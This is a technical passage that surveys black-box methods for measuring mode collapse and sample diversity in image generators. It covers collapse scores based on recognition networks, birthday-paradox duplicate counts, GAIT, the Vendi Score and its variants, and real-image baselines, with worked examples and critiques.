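People who use a commercial image generator can generate images but usually don't have its training data or weights. They can still check whether the images are too similar to one another.

### Repeated identities

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, looked for within-mode collapse under these conditions. They tested whether GANs generate the same person or the same vehicle too often. Their method has four steps:

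1. Generate about 10,000 images to serve as anchors, and up to a million others.
2. Pass all of them through a recognition network, which gives pictures of the same person or vehicle similar vectors.
3. For each anchor, count how many of the other images lie within a fixed distance. The anchor with the most neighbours is the worst case.
4. Calculate a score for how crowded the space around an anchor is.

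The counting in step 3 comes from spatial statistics, where researchers use it to test whether points on a map are clustered. For step 4, the distance $d$ between two images is the angle between their vectors divided by $\pi$, and their similarity is

$$s = \frac{e^{\max(0,\,\theta-d)}-1}{e^{\theta}-1}$$

This is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for any distance above $\theta$, which is meant to be the largest distance between two pictures of the same person. If $\bar{s}$ is the anchor's average similarity to a random sample of generated images, its Monte Carlo-based Collapse Score is

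$$\text{MCCS} = \frac{1}{1-\log \bar{s}}$$

A higher score is worse. About 10,000 images were enough for a stable score.

| Generator | Training images | Average score | Score of worst anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | FFHQ faces | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Progressive GAN | CelebA-HQ faces | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2 | LSUN cars | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| BigGAN | LSUN cars | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that all four GANs suffer from strong within-mode collapse. The scores for faces and cars are not comparable because they come from different recognition networks, so comparisons between GANs on the same images are more useful. For example, Progressive GAN also scored worse than StyleGAN at each of four image sizes when both were trained on CelebA-HQ. Packing, the technique from PacGAN, lowered another GAN's worst score from 0.84 to 0.73, which fits the earlier finding that packing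 reduces duplicates.

The scores are hard to interpret. Under the formula, StyleGAN's worst score of 0.64 corresponds to an average similarity $\bar{s}$ of $e^{1-1/0.64} \approx 0.57$. No similarity exceeds 1, and images farther than $\theta$ count as 0, so at least 57% of StyleGAN's faces would have to match the worst anchor. Even with base-10 logarithms, the figure would be 27%. StyleGAN's faces are far more varied than that. Either $\theta$ was much too large to separate one person from another, or the scores in the table come from a different formula than the published one.

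Looking at the generated faces directly is simpler and gives clearer evidence. Wu, Wang and colleagues took a million faces generated by a StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ and printed the 80 nearest to the worst anchor and the 80 nearest to a randomly chosen face. The first 80 looked almost identical, while the second 80 were quite diverse. The generator therefore made the repeated face at least 80 times in a million. If its true rate were 80 in a million, the birthday paradox test would need samples of about 21,000 faces to have a 50% chance of finding that face more than once.

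### When the recognition network is wrong

The recognition networks were trained on real photographs, so they might confuse generated faces that a person could tell apart. Wu, Wang and colleagues checked the networks' results on generated images by hand and judged them highly reliable, but acknowledge that some errors are inevitable.

Rare errors can matter because the method searches for the anchor with the most neighbours. Suppose the network wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, but ten times as often for one type of face that was rare in its own training data. Among a million generated images, an ordinary face would have about 100 false neighbours and a face of this type about 1,000. The search could then select a face that the network confuses with others rather than one that the generator repeats. This is unlikely for StyleGAN because the 80 faces were nearly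 identical, but confirming that required a person to inspect them.

### Automated duplicate counting

Recognition networks can also help with the birthday paradox test. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (Izutov, 2018) used one called FaceNet to select the most similar pairs of faces, which a person then checked. The GAN was trained on about 20,000 photographs, and more than half of the batches of 250 generated faces contained a duplicate.

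Izutov squares the batch size, 250, to get a support size of about 60,000, three times the number of training photographs. The more exact formula for equally likely images gives 45,000. Both figures estimate the inverse of the probability that two samples match, not the number of distinct images. The generator repeated itself less often than one that had memorized the training set would, since random draws from 20,000 photographs produce a duplicate in half of all batches of about 167. Izutov also compares the result with Arora and Zhang's figures for DCGAN and ALI, but those came from smaller images, a different dataset and pairs selected by pixel distance.

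In *GAIT*, Gallego, Vani and colleagues (2020) removed the need for a person by counting two samples as duplicates if their distance is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. With $m$ samples and $c$ duplicates, they estimate the number of modes as $m(m-1)/c$. This is correct only if $c$ counts each pair twice. If it counts each pair once, a generator with ten equally common modes would appear to have 20.

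They also proposed a measure that needs no sharp threshold. It comes from ecology, where a forest of ten very similar species counts as less diverse than one of ten very different species. The similarity of two samples is $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, and the effective number of modes among $n$ samples is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n k(x_i,x_j)\Big)\right)$$

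The inner sum is a sample's average similarity to the whole set, including itself. If the samples form ten equal-sized groups, identical within each group and completely different between groups, every average is 1/10 and the result is 10.

The scale $\sigma$ determines how close two samples must be to count as similar. If it is tiny, every sample counts as its own mode, and if it is huge, all the samples count as one mode. On 1,000 points from a mixture of six Gaussians, the estimated number of modes stayed close to six over a range of scales, so a user who didn't know the number could have found it.

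Real digits gave no such plateau. To test a GAN trained on MNIST, Gallego and colleagues reduced each image to two coordinates with a map fitted to the entire training set. They then chose $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ so that 1,000 real digits gave about ten modes. The test therefore used real data and a known number of modes, although its formula requires neither.

With this scale, the estimate for the GAN rose during training and levelled off once the generator was producing all ten digits, long before the images stopped improving. Setting the scale this way requires a dataset with an agreed number of modes.

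### Average similarity

An older way to measure variety is to average the similarity of many pairs of images from the same class. Researchers often used MS-SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images at several levels of detail. A high average suggests that the generator makes nearly the same image of that class every time. Mixing classes would hide this repetition, because a dog and a ship look so different. The generator therefore has to take the class as an input, or a classifier has to sort its images.

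The average dissimilarity between pairs of samples is also a poor measure of variety. If a generator makes $m$ completely different images equally often, the average is $1-1/m$. This is 0.999 for 1,000 images and 0.99 for 100, so losing 90% of the 1,000 images lowers the average by only 0.009.

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows that the average distance between samples can be higher for a set with duplicates than for a more varied one. For 16 points in a square with sides of length 1, the average was highest, at 0.91, when four points were stacked at each corner, and 0.71 for a more varied arrangement.

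### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, developed a measure that uses the whole pattern of similarities instead of their average. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical samples. The similarities of all pairs among $n$ samples form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

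with $0 \log 0$ counted as 0. The eigenvalues add up to 1, like the shares of different species in a forest, so the score is the effective number of completely different samples.

Suppose we have four samples that form two identical pairs with nothing in common. Then

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the score is $e^{\log 2} = 2$. If all four samples are identical, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 1. If three are identical and the fourth is completely different, they are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75. The score therefore falls when one mode is under-represented, even if it is not missing.

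The GAIT measure and the Vendi Score give the same results in these examples, but they differ when samples are only partly similar. For two samples with a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi Score is 1.75 and the GAIT measure is 1.33.

Friedman and Dieng tested two GANs that both produced all 1,000 digit triples in Stacked MNIST. The third column below is the effective number of triples, calculated from their predicted frequencies alone.

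| Source of images | Triples found | Effective number of triples | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioned GAN | 1,000 | 921.0 | 746.7 |
| PresGAN | 1,000 | 948.7 | 866.6 |
| Real images | 1,000 | 950.8 | 943.7 |

The Vendi Score shows a shortfall in diversity that the mode count does not show. Part of this shortfall comes from triples that the self-conditioned GAN generated too rarely, but uneven frequencies cannot explain all of it. Friedman and Dieng conclude that the score captures more aspects of diversity than the mode count.

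The rest of the shortfall is not evidence of repetition within a triple. The similarity function in this experiment compares the probabilities that a digit classifier gives to the 1,000 triples:

$$k(x,x') = \sum_y \sqrt{p(y|x)\,p(y|x')}$$

If the classifier is certain about every image, two images of the same triple have a similarity of 1, however differently they are drawn. The Vendi Score then exactly equals the effective number of triples. It can be lower only if the classifier is unsure about some images, so the remaining gap probably reflects ambiguous digits. Like the mode count, this version of the score depends on labelled digits and cannot detect a generator that stores one clear drawing of each.

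### Criticism of the Vendi Score

The choice of similarity function affects the Vendi Score in other ways. In Stein and colleagues' experiment with DiT, strong guidance sharply lowered the score computed with DINOv2 features but hardly changed the score computed with MAE features.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that the score can fall when one sample moves away from all the others. They placed three points on a circle, with gaps of 0.6 and 1.4 radians between neighboring points, and used the cosine of the angle between two points as their similarity. Moving the third point another 0.1 radians away from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

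This happens because the cosine is negative when the angle between two vectors is greater than 90 degrees. Two exactly opposite vectors have a similarity of −1, and their Vendi Score is 1, the same as for two identical vectors. Inception's features are never negative, so this case cannot arise with them, but it can with extractors such as DINOv2.

The Vendi score can also depend on sample size. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, calculated it for growing sets of ImageNet photographs. With cosine similarity and DINOv2 features, the score had almost settled at 5,000 photographs. With the Gaussian similarity function that GAIT also uses, it was still rising at 20,000, about the largest number for which the calculation is practical. When the score is still rising, two generators can be compared only if their samples are the same size.

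Ospanov and Farnia propose keeping only the $t$ largest eigenvalues and dividing the sum of the rest equally among them. With $t = 10{,}000$, the score settled soon after 10,000 samples. It also tracked the variety of the output from a StyleGAN3 and a StyleGAN-XL when Ospanov and Farnia varied the truncation of each generator's inputs. The user still has to choose the Gaussian's scale, which they set to 30 for ImageNet and 35 for faces.

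A single number also has to balance common images against rare ones. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) therefore introduces versions with an adjustable order $q$:

$$\text{Vendi}_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original Vendi Score is the limit as the order $q$ approaches 1. If 90% of a generator's samples are identical cats and 10% are identical dogs, and a cat and a dog have zero similarity, the score is 1.90 for $q = 0.1$, 1.38 for the original and 1.11 for infinite $q$. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order gives rare modes more weight, which also means the score barely falls when the dogs are under-represented.

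In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) argue that scores based on entropy do not distinguish well enough between clusters of near-duplicates and broad coverage. They instead link all the samples into the shortest possible network and use the sum of the squared link lengths, divided by four, as the score. They tested it mostly on text.

This has a serious drawback for detecting mode collapse. Exact duplicates add links of length zero, so two identical cats and two identical dogs get the same score as three identical cats and one dog. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first set and 1.75 for the second.

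### Narrow generators and narrow datasets

Suppose one GAN is trained on photographs of golden retrievers and reproduces their distribution perfectly, while another is trained on photographs of a hundred breeds but collapses to golden retrievers. Their samples could have exactly the same distribution, so no test that uses only samples can identify which GAN has collapsed.

This problem affects one of the experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues. They started with 18,000 faces of different people, then made a second dataset by adding 1,000 copies each of three faces. The worst anchor's score was 0.59 for a StyleGAN trained on the first dataset and 0.81 for one trained on the second, while FID hardly changed (15.36 and 15.93). The score detected the repetition, but each of the three faces made up almost 5% of the second dataset, so a generator that often produced them could have been reproducing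 its training data correctly.

The same doubt applies to their test on flowers. The GAN was trained on 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and its worst anchor scored 0.84, which they interpreted as strong collapse. But the recognition network was trained to identify kinds of flower, not individual plants. Even a perfect generator would make each kind about 1% of the time, so in a million images, a typical anchor would be the same kind of flower as about 10,000 others.

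Scoring real images the same way can resolve the ambiguity. Friedman and Dieng did this for several datasets, using Inception features and cosine similarity. The last column below gives each generator's score as a fraction of the real images' score.

| Dataset | Generator | Vendi Score, generated | Vendi Score, real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VDVAE (variational autoencoder) | 12.87 | 19.50 | 66% |
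| CIFAR-10 | IDDPM (diffusion model) | 16.86 | 19.50 | 86% |
| LSUN cats | StyleGAN2 | 13.55 | 15.12 | 90% |
| LSUN cats | ADM (diffusion model) | 13.09 | 15.12 | 87% |
| LSUN bedrooms | StyleGAN2 | 8.76 | 8.99 | 97% |
| LSUN bedrooms | ADM (diffusion model) | 7.97 | 8.99 | 89% |

StyleGAN2's generated bedrooms score much lower than VDVAE's images of animals and vehicles, but so do real bedroom photos. The real-image baseline shows that StyleGAN2's low score comes almost entirely from the dataset, while VDVAE has lost variety as measured by Inception.

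For this purpose, an outsider needs only the training photographs' score, which a developer could publish without releasing the images. The developer would also have to name the feature extractor, the similarity function and the sample size. For repeated faces, it may be enough to know that no person appears twice in the training set. FFHQ contains 70,000 photographs with no repeated people, so if a StyleGAN trained on it keeps producing the same person, the repetition comes from the generator. A score for real FFHQ photographs would show how many of the matches are the recognition network's mistakes.

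A baseline can show that a low score is abnormal, but a normal score does not prove that every mode is present. Friedman and Dieng warn that even random noise can get a high Vendi Score. Suppose half the training set is copies of one cat image and half is copies of one dog image, and a generator replaces every dog with the same unrecognizable blob. If neither the dog nor the blob has anything in common with the cat, the real and generated sets both score 2.
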